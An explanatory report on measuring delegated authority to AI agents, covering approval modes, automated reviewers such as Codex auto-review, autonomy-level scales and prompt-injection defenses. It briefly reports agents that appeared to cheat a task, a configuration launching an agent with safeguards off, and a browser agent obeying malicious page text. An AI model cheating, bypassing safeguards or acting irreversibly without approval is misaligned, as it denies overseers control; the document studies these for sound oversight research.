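# Measuring how much decision authority is delegated to autonomous AI

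## Why measure how much authority AI is given?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Its delegated authority is the range of decisions and actions it may take without a person's prior consent. Most public discussion of AI progress is about what AI systems can do or how many people use them. Delegated authority is separate from both, and it can grow or stay small whether or not test scores rise.

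Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to free some space on a company server, and the agent finds a folder of old backups and writes a command to delete it. The agent might show the programmer the command and wait for approval, or it might run the command without asking, in which case the programmer may find out later from a log or never find out. The model and the command are the same in both cases. Both end well if the backups are disposable, but if the folder holds the only copy of something, the programmer has a chance to notice before it is deleted only if the agent waits for approval.

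A language model by itself produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, describe as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that handles things like memory and access to tools. Claude Code, for example, is the scaffold that lets Anthropic's Claude models work as coding agents. Each action an agent takes through a tool, such as running a command or editing a file, is a tool call. A permission mode determines which tool calls go ahead and which wait for a person's approval. Claude Code has a "YOLO mode", switched on with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, in which the agent doesn't ask for approval (Breunig, 2025, *Delegation is the AI Metric that Matters*).

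Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. Colleagues can review the change before they merge it into the shared code. This gives people a second chance to reject an agent's work, in addition to approving or refusing its individual actions. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls without anyone approving them, and a person may still read every line before the change is merged. Whether an agent acted without approval and whether anyone checked its work therefore need to be measured separately.

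*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual names for these arrangements: human *in* the loop, where a person approves each decision, and human *on* the loop, where a person monitors and steps in on exceptions.

### Capability, permission and use

It is easy to run together what a model can do, what somebody permits it to do, and what it does in use.

People may give an AI more authority than it can handle, or less. Breunig remarks that a novice with an app-building tool is "delegating like mad", perhaps because the novice couldn't supervise a coding agent anyway, or perhaps because the product is only a toy. Meanwhile, an expert may keep a task that the agent would do perfectly well. Anthropic uses the term deployment overhang for the gap that arises when models are given less autonomy than they can handle. Permission settings also don't show how closely people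 supervise an agent. A user who has turned off every approval prompt may still watch the screen and interrupt often. That user can be supervising more closely than one with stricter settings who approves every request without reading it.

Capability tests measure only what a model can do. The test's builder decides what the agent may access during the test, so the score does not show what a hospital or a bank would allow. Scores are also a weaker guide to capability at work than they seem. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers, but the exam mostly rewards recalling memorized knowledge, which is a small part of practicing law. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described an agent with 70% accuracy. It might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case an employer can delegate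 those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, in which case an employer can delegate very little. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these cases.

### The normal-technology thesis

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that people will hand over authority slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They present the idea that AI is a normal technology as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI.

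The prediction rests on a distinction between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. Methods can improve very fast, but organizations can't change at that speed. The essay's standard example is the electrification of factories. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity, because the gains came only when owners rebuilt the whole factory layout around the production line.

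Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where errors can do serious harm. In earlier work, they collected about 50 applications that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used decades-old statistics, mainly regression. A more ambitious hospital tool, the health-software company Epic's sepsis predictor, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions depended partly on doctors having already made the diagnosis. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to permit the next.

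People can also keep control of AI without approving each step. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats step-by-step approval as one extreme and trusting the model entirely as the other. Between them it lists audits, monitoring that calls in a person when the AI's behavior strays, circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives an agent only the access its task requires. It also recommends making actions reversible. As machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human jobs becomes specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Narayanan's 2026 keynote compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who steers while the machine does the lifting.

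If the thesis is right, delegation should trail capability, with the longest lag where errors do the most harm. When a new model can do a job well in the lab, an organization will first try it where mistakes do little harm, with people checking, and find out how it fails. The essay argues that before anyone grants the system access to consequential decisions, it "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical ...". If the record is good, the organization will widen the system's permissions a little, then repeat the process from the start for the next, more consequential class of decisions. Each increase in authority should therefore come after the evidence that justifies it.

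The difference between reliability and capability matters here. Narayanan's team measured both for models that three leading AI companies had released over roughly 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, used where stakes are high, and automated, but not all three. If that is right, and if organizations behave as the thesis expects, delegation in high-stakes work should have tracked the small gains in reliability rather than the large gains in accuracy.

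Interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) widely treat a human in the loop as today's default and expect a move to human on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wants to build up confidence and then "incrementally release the human". This stated intention is weaker evidence than a log of what the company later permitted.

People may also become worse at supervising AI as they rely on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, argues that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. If this is right, a handover could be gradual and well documented at every step and still leave supervisors who can no longer judge the work.

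### The bottleneck argument

The rival prediction is that competition will remove human steps before anyone has shown that removing them is safe. The normal-technology essay contains part of the case for this. Narayanan and Kapoor write that requiring approval for every action greatly reduces the benefit of automation, so either the human becomes a rubber stamp or the system "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They also call letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation".

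The temptation to drop human approvals grows as AI agents get faster. If a job consists of *n* tool calls, each taking the agent *a* seconds to make and a person *h* seconds to approve, the job takes *n*(*a* + *h*) seconds with approvals and *na* seconds without them. Dropping approvals therefore makes it 1 + *h*/*a* times faster. With illustrative figures of ten seconds for the agent and thirty for the person, the job becomes four times faster. If a new model cuts the agent's time to two seconds, the person accounts for nearly all of the delay, and dropping approvals makes the job sixteen times faster, even though the agent is no more reliable than before. If one firm drops approvals, its rivals have to match its speed or explain to customers why they don't.

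AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Its main example is medicine, where doctors started using ChatGPT while hospitals were still deliberating over sepsis predictors. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group expects the fastest adoption inside the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and are very good at using AI.

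In the medical example, the doctor still makes the decision, so the figure measures consultation rather than delegation. The example does count against the idea that institutions control the pace of adoption, because a doctor who asks AI to check a treatment plan for red flags has bypassed the hospital's procurement office. The other side's main statistic doesn't measure delegation either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, this came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor guide to importance, since a government staffer could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is a fair objection, but it leaves neither hours nor the number of users as a way to establish how much people have let AI decide.

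Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that unsafe automation is bad business. They cite self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, pulled ahead, while Cruise, which had been more aggressive, lost its license and later failed. They think the link between safety and success was causal, though four companies in one industry are weak evidence. They also give a counterexample. Social media firms raced to adopt feeds run by recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators stopped them, in part because it is hard to trace a given harm to a given product.

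I expect the disagreement to depend on how a single firm decides whether to keep a human check. A firm drops the check when the time saved is worth more than the losses the firm itself expects to bear.

An orderly handover of authority to AI is most plausible where failures are visible and have an obvious owner, as when a car crash is quickly traced to the car's maker. A race to hand over authority is more plausible in work like maintaining a billing system, where a subtly wrong change may not be traced to anyone for years.

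### What delegation data can add

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that until "strong AGI" arrives (roughly, AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper), industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced the systems are reliable. All the signatories thought current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems.

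They also assumed that AI in this period wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long. But by May 2026, Rabanser and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, accepted mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The capability arrived earlier than they had assumed, and whether the handover of authority has stayed slow is now an empirical question.

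The two camps disagree about whether AI agents will be given more authority after they have a record of reliability or before. Benchmarks can't settle this, because both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a September 2025 guide in their *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter that their forecast of slow impact holds even if capabilities advance rapidly, so higher scores wouldn't count against either side. Comparing dated records of what agents are allowed to do with dated evidence of how well they do it would bear directly on the disagreement. Narayanan's slides on the thesis list measures for each stage of a technology's spread, from benchmarks through product trials and surveys to economic indicators. They don't include delegated authority, though it would show a change in working practice well before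 the economic indicators did.

Drew Breunig had made a broader case for such data in July 2025, arguing that the way to follow AI's progress is to watch which decisions experts delegate, not benchmarks. Breunig compares AI to online shopping, where adoption took longer than building the technology. The first secure purchase took place in 1994, but only 22% of Americans had bought anything online by 2000, and it took until 2016 to reach 79%. Shoppers started with books and CDs, and became more willing to buy online as companies added guarantees and seller ratings. For AI, Breunig would track how many people use it, how often, for what share of their tasks and for which kinds. Breunig would also measure their "posture", which ranges from avoidance through supervision to full delegation. One expert programmer, for instance, avoided AI for writing in the language Rust, supervised it on most tasks,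 and delegated the tidying of test code.

Breunig concedes that delegation is an imperfect measure of capability, since people may delegate more because the model or the product around it improved, because they trust it more, or because they are lazy. Watching experts helps because they can tell good work from bad, but they also get tired and face deadlines. These mixed causes are less of a problem for the dispute about caution. If the bottleneck argument is right, delegation should rise without a matching rise in reliability.

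Slow delegation would be harder to interpret, because it might mean either that agents hadn't yet earned trust or that people had decided to keep the work. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue for something like the second, on the grounds that total automation is only one direction AI could take.

The quality of the data also depends on how terms are defined. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92, with "no additional guidance or corrections from a human" in the final run. Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that Google never defined that standard. Its engineers had built a system to kill and restart stuck agents. After an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, the engineers had also added countermeasures and run the task again. Google did not make clear whether the final run had needed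 any manual restarts, approvals or fixes.

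## What counts as an autonomous action?

Google reported that its agents had worked without human guidance, but readers had to guess what counted as guidance. Percentages can be unclear in the same way. If a company reports that its agents take 95% of their actions without human approval, the figure means little unless the company also says what it counted as one action, which actions it included in the total, what it counted as human involvement, and whether approval by another AI counted as oversight. Changing any of these choices can change the figure substantially, even if the agents' behavior stays the same.

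### Agents, autonomy and authority

To count autonomous actions, researchers must first decide which systems are agents, and there is no standard definition. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data-protection authority's research lab, notes that the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* found around ten definitions.

The definition of an agent affects how much autonomy a study finds. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires that a language model direct its own processes and tool use. Read literally, OpenAI's definition excludes a coding assistant that waits for approval at every step. A survey that used it would omit the most closely supervised systems and so overstate how freely agents act. Anthropic's *Measuring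 AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only that a system have tools to act with, so it includes closely supervised assistants.

Autonomy is also different from authority. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) defines authority as which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy as how independently it makes them in practice. A purchasing agent that may order $10,000 of stock but asks about every order has a good deal of authority and little autonomy. An agent that can only search a catalogue has almost no authority, even if it runs all night without consulting anyone. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly separates an agent's autonomy from its action space, meaning the tools, permissions and systems within its reach.

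The term "autonomy" itself has two senses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without user involvement, so a researcher could assess it from the product's design and settings. Anthropic treats autonomy as something that emerges during use from the model, the user and the product together, so measuring it requires usage logs.

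*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. A log can record that an agent placed a trade without asking for approval, but not who is accountable for any loss, so a count of unapproved actions captures only part of delegation in this sense.

### Ten thousand Codex actions

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where it can act without approval. By default, it can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands. It needs the user's approval for anything else, such as accessing the network. In April 2026, OpenAI released a mode in which a separate Codex agent approves or denies these actions instead of the user.

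*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a snapshot, labelled illustrative, of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 crossed its boundary. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those that crossed and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

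Under manual approval, all 720 boundary-crossing actions would have gone to a person, so Codex would have taken 9,280 of 10,000 actions (92.8%) without human approval. With the automated reviewer, only three reached a person, which raises the share to 99.97%. If only boundary-crossing actions are counted, the share rises from 0% to 99.6% (717 of 720).

| Measure | Manual approval | Automated reviewer |
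|---|---|---|
| All actions: share not put to a person | 92.8% | 99.97% |
| Boundary-crossing actions: share not put to a person | 0% | 99.6% |
| All actions: share with no reviewer, human or automated | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Boundary-crossing actions: share with no reviewer, human or automated | 0% | 0% |

The new mode raises the share of actions counted as autonomous by seven percentage points across all actions, but from 0% to 99.6% across boundary-crossing actions, where people have handed over nearly every decision they used to make. If the automated reviewer counts as oversight, the share does not change. The boundary-crossing figure is the informative one for whether people still decide, because the 9,280 sandboxed actions never went to a person under either arrangement.

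Trębacz and colleagues also report an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions. This is the share of actions that were not denied (9,993 of 10,000 in the snapshot), which differs from the share taken without a person. The 99.6% figure includes the four denied actions that Codex replaced without asking anyone. Counting only the boundary-crossing actions that the reviewer approved gives 713 of 720, or 99.0%.

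The sandbox boundary is also only a rough guide to how consequential an action is. Many requests that cross it are mundane network calls or simple scripts, while an agent that stays inside it can still overwrite a day's unsaved work. If OpenAI moved some common network calls inside the boundary, the 92.8% would rise even if Codex behaved the same way. Two companies with different sandboxes therefore can't compare their percentages directly.

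### Calls, runs and tasks

The tool call is the easiest unit to count, and sometimes the only one available. Anthropic analyzed 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. It warns that this over-represents work with long strings of calls, such as repeated file edits. If one agent makes 500 small code edits and another makes a single payment, the edits are 99.8% of the calls, and any average over the calls mostly reflects the edits.

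An agent can seem much less autonomous when the unit is a whole run instead of a single call. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) took recorded runs by one Claude model on two agent benchmarks and worked out where different approval rules would have paused it. The 1,209 runs with no simulated attack contained 8,761 calls. A rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have paused the agent 1,895 times, leaving 78% of calls free of approval. But of the 770 runs in which the agent completed its task, only 118, or 15%, would have finished without a pause. A rule that stopped only high-severity actions would have left 88% of calls free of approval and let 41% of the completed runs finish without a pause. All of these figures are projections from the same recorded behavior, since no one ran the agent again with the rules in place.

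Step-based scores also depend on how finely an agent divides its work. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) proposes an Autonomy Index equal to one minus the ratio of human interventions to steps. An agent that completes an audit in 50 steps with five interventions scores 90%. If its next version splits the same audit into 100 steps and the auditors still intervene five times, it scores 95%.

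Trumpler and colleagues count tasks instead. Their score is *w*₁ × *IR* + *w*₂ × (1 − *CR*), where *IR* is the share of tasks that the agent generated itself, *CR* is the share on which it consulted someone, and the two weights add up to one. An agent that generates 90% of its tasks and consults on half of them scores 0.70 with equal weights, but 0.58 if an organization that cares more about control sets *w*₂ to 0.8. Counting tasks doesn't fully solve the splitting problem either, since an agent can raise its *IR* by breaking an assignment into more tasks of its own.

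Decisions would be the most natural unit for measuring authority, but logs don't record them. A single decision, such as which database to use, may lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a person or a classifier has to work out who made that decision.

### Which actions to include, and how heavily

Agents spend much of their time reading, so a count of their actions that includes reading can hide a change in how they affect the world. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read data, analyze it or change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads.

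Suppose the number of tool calls that change something rises from 27 to 65 in every 100, while people continue to approve 20 calls, all of which change something. The share of all calls made without approval stays at 80%, but the share of *changes* made without approval rises from 26% (7 of 27) to 69% (45 of 65).

Among the changes, reversibility matters a great deal. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit automation and puts reversibility above the other four (severity, time pressure, ease of checking and exposure to attackers), because being able to undo an error turns it into a cost. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a suggested policy:

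| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1 | The agent can fully restore the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible, such as disclosing private data | Never act alone |

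Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools and labeled 62.1% as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible. Among the tools that have an effect, the irreversible share is 57%. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible. Both figures can be right because Waghmare and Sufi counted the available tools, while Anthropic counted the calls agents made.

The labels are not very reliable, though. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, 75 matched the draft label and 67 were higher. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what happens afterwards. In one set of tests, a colleague edited a file after the agent had edited it, and restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work every time.

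Severity needs its own rating. A bank can unfreeze an account it froze by mistake, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Stein rates severity by the occupation a tool supports, using a US government scale of how much that occupation's decisions matter. This works for thousands of tools at once, but it gives a high score to a trivial action in a high-stakes job.

Each action's rating can be turned into a weight. The measure is then the total weight of the unapproved actions divided by the total weight of all actions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives weights for scoring the tools an agent holds: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for a reversible change and 5 for an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer. It warns that adding up the weights lets a long list of harmless tools dominate the score. For example, 40 tools that read internal data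 score 20, while three tools that make irreversible changes score 15.

The same thing happens with actions. Suppose an agent runs 90 internal queries, makes nine reversible changes and sends one wire transfer. If a person approves only the transfer, 99% of the actions are unapproved. If the person approves only one query, the figure is also 99%, so the raw count is the same for sensible and useless supervision. The weights above give 93% and 99%, which is only a small difference, because they count ten queries as much as one transfer. With a weight of 500 for the transfer, the figures become 12% and 99.9%. Someone has to choose the weights, and weighting helps only if the gaps between them are as large as the gaps in possible harm.

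### Approvals, interruptions and standing permissions

People can be involved in an agent's action by approving it beforehand, being able to interrupt it, reviewing it later, or setting a rule that allows it. These give very different amounts of control. For example, reviewing a deletion afterward can't prevent it, and someone who could interrupt an agent isn't supervising it if they aren't watching.

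Anthropic reports that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had a human in the loop "in some way". Neither figure is the share of actions that a person approved. Restricted permissions count as a safeguard even if nobody is watching the agent. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also argues that an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest when approval of its actions is a formality.

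Standing permissions are the hardest to classify. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One configuration file always allowed the command that starts another Codex agent with safeguards switched off. Suppose a user saves the Python rule once and the agent then runs 3,000 Python commands. Whether all 3,000 count as approved by a person or as autonomous depends on whether the rule counts as consent. The rule also restricts very little, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere.

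A standing permission can be much tighter than this. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than individual actions, and they call the set of actions these rules allow a delegation envelope. In their example, an agent may rebook an employee's trip by itself only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. The more severe an action is, the surer the agent must be that it is allowed.

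Armesto and Kolb's envelope of authorized actions also covers sequences, because two actions that are permitted separately can be forbidden together. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. Checking each action separately would miss this violation. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring the size of the envelope and the share of unauthorized actions that an agent carries out without escalating them. They have no field results yet, but their approach suggests reporting actions taken under standing rules separately, along with the text of the rules.

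### Completing a task with at most *k* interventions

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems by measuring the share of attempted tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions, a metric called TCR@*k*. At *k* = 0 the agent must finish alone, and with no limit on *k* the metric becomes the ordinary completion rate that benchmarks report. Splitting a task into more steps doesn't raise the score, and harmless reads don't affect it, because only consequential actions can require an intervention.

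The research concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A common defense is to ask the user before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues study an alternative that labels data as trusted or untrusted and asks only when an action fails a fixed security policy. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policy into account when planning. They tested several designs with the same OpenAI model, o3-mini, on the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work. At *k* = 0, the agent that asked about every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks. Adding the policy check to that agent raised its completion rate to 35.5%. An existing system called FIDES reached 50.1%, and Prudentia reached 59.1%.

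Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, approving each one takes ten interventions, while vouching for the email takes one. The task then succeeds at *k* = 1 instead of *k* = 10, even though the AI takes the same ten actions. The user gives more authority with that single answer, so *k* measures how often people are interrupted rather than how much they allow.

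Kolluri and colleagues also report the total number of interventions, but only over completed tasks, so an agent can lower its total by failing the tasks that need the most approvals. TCR@*k* avoids this by keeping failed tasks in the denominator. Both measures use simulated interventions. The researchers counted the points where the agent would have had to ask for approval and assumed the user would say yes. The policy check replaces a person only in guarding against attacks, and it won't catch an agent that has misunderstood its instructions.

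The result still depends on which actions count as consequential. In a second set of tests, on simulated websites, the researchers classed clicking and typing as consequential but not closing a browser tab, which makes sense for the attacks they had in mind. Waghmare and Sufi, however, rate closing a tab as hard to recover from. When they closed tabs holding unsaved text in a rich-text editor, reopening the tabs did not restore the text in Chromium, Firefox or Safari.

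### What a reported figure must state

Anyone who publishes a share of actions taken without human approval should state:

- the unit, and roughly how many units make up a typical piece of work;
- which actions are in the denominator, and who or what classified them as consequential;
- what counted as human involvement, with standing permissions reported separately;
- whether approval by an automated reviewer counted as oversight;
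- any weights, alongside the unweighted figure;
- the product, dates, permission mode and sandbox boundary.

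## What levels of autonomy do agents in use have?

Few organizations publish logs of what their agents do, so outsiders can rarely calculate what share of actions agents took without approval. Researchers often assign an autonomy level instead, which is a step on a scale of how much a system does without a person. This takes much less data, and sometimes a product's manual is enough. But the scales differ in what they measure, and a manual may not describe how an agent behaves in practice.

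### Booking a trip at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suppose an employee has to travel to a conference in Lisbon and has an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and pay. Its developers could set it up at any of the five levels without changing its model or tools.

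At Level 1, the employee is the operator. They plan the trip, open the airline's website and compare flights, and the agent helps when they ask, for example by summarizing the baggage rules. The agent can suggest a cheaper flight, but the employee decides whether the saving is worth a 5 a.m. departure.

At Level 2, the employee and the agent are collaborators. The agent drafts a plan and the employee edits it, perhaps choosing the hotel themselves and leaving the flight search to the agent. The two work at the same time, and the employee can take over the agent's part at any time.

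At Level 3, the agent plans and books the trip, and the employee is a consultant. The agent asks about the employee's preferences, such as how far from the venue they are willing to stay. The employee can request changes but may be unable to take over the booking.

At Level 4, the employee is an approver. The agent picks the hotel itself and contacts the employee only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as pay. It might request approval for a $900 booking without having asked what the employee wanted from a hotel.

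At Level 5, the employee is an observer. The agent books the whole trip, and if a hotel's website rejects the payment, it tries again or books a different hotel. The employee can read the activity log but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang rated agents based on the versions available in June 2025. They placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's browser agent Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Their two examples at Level 5, Voyager and The AI Scientist, were research systems.

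A higher level doesn't always mean much more risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that an agent that can earn money after a simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that earns money alone. The scale also doesn't show whether a person is involved, because the "user" is whoever issues the request, which may be another AI. If a company's scheduling agent asks the travel agent to book the trip, the two could collaborate closely at Level 2 without anyone at the company knowing.

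### What an agent can do and what it may do

Some definitions treat autonomy as an ability. Lassiter and Bent's survey, for example, describes it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. On a scale like this, an agent's level rises when its developer installs a better model, even if its owner still insists on approving everything. The same upgrade would not change the agent's level on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale.

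In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) use separate scales to rate what an AI system can do and what it is allowed to do. The company uses these scales as part of its process for approving AI systems.

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or return simple results | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it ("hands on") |
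| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Advise, while people take every action ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | Carry out a workflow under supervision ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single steps ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run entire operations, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand ("mind off") |

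Reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its allowed autonomy. They then lower the allowed level until they consider the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at Level 1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs with less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of Level 4 but operates at Level 3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at Level 3, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. The company is deliberately keeping a deployment overhang, for the reason the normal-technology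 thesis would predict. However, two examples that a company picked to illustrate its own framework are weak evidence about companies in general.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. At ExxonMobil's Level 3, an agent can act without approval if people can reverse the action. The paper's example is a coding agent that commits changes to a shared repository. That agent stays at Level 3 however many unapproved commits it makes, but it would be at Level 4 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale if it contacted its user only when it got stuck.

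### Why one product has several levels

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 prominent agents publicly available at the end of 2025.

| Type of agent | Number | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 |
| Browser and device agents | 5 | 4–5 |
| Business platforms, while someone designs an agent | 13 | 1–2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | (same 13) | often 3–5 |

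These ranges arise partly because a single product can operate at different levels. A chat assistant may answer a question at Level 1 and then carry out a "deep research" task at Level 3 or above in the same window. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realize when a request will lead to actions outside the chat. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, an employee designs an agent step by step, with approvals on by default. Once the agent is running, a change in the customer database can trigger it to act at Level 5, with nobody present.

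A product can span several levels of autonomy because developers build the approval rules into the software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting in that software that an organization can adjust for each task, tool or policy.

Codex can apply three rules in one session. Sandboxed commands run without review. If the user has turned on the automated reviewer, it handles requests such as visiting a new website. But according to OpenAI's undated documentation page *Auto-review*, a request to operate a desktop application still goes to the user. A developer who asks Codex to fix a bug, look up an error message online and test the result in a desktop app may therefore be asked to approve only the use of the app.

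*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* assigns an autonomy level to each deployment rather than to each product. It defines a deployment by its model version, tools, credentials, settings and accountable owner, among other things. A bank that runs the same product with read-only access in one department and payment credentials in another therefore has two deployments to rate.

The Index cannot show how common each level is among agents in general. It includes only products that reach at least Level 2, and where users can configure a product, the researchers rated the most capable version. It also excludes agents that companies build for internal use. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), reports that autonomy levels are rising, but the 2024 edition used substantially different criteria, so comparing the two editions wouldn't establish a trend.

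### When browser and computer-use agents ask

Computer-use agents operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, and browser agents do the same on websites. They can often reach any account their user is signed in to, so the points at which they stop to ask the user matter a great deal.

At the end of 2025, some browser agents asked for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, while command-line agents typically asked before editing files or running commands. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no real opportunity to steer a task once it had started. They found no safety evaluation or outside testing specific to Comet, although security researchers had shown in 2025 that it could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. Perplexity gave Comet some of the highest autonomy in the Index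 while publishing very little evidence that it was safe, which is a counterexample to the orderly handover that the normal-technology thesis expects.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang require an off switch even at Level 5, but four of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented way for a user to stop them.

OpenAI's undated documentation page *Computer Use* says Codex must get the user's consent before it operates each application on a Mac. If the user chooses "Always allow", Codex may use that application in later tasks without asking. Codex may still ask before sensitive or disruptive actions, and OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves payments or credentials. OpenAI also prevents Codex from operating terminal apps or Codex itself, because doing so could bypass its security rules.

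"Always allow" is a standing permission, like the saved rules for Python commands, and it can be very broad. Someone who always allows Codex to use a web browser has given it access to their email, their bank and any other site where they are signed in, though Codex may still ask further questions.

When Codex uses tools that connect it to other services, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that any call the tool marks as destructive always requires approval. This protects users only if the tool's developer has applied the label correctly. If the automated reviewer is on, software rather than a person may give the approval.

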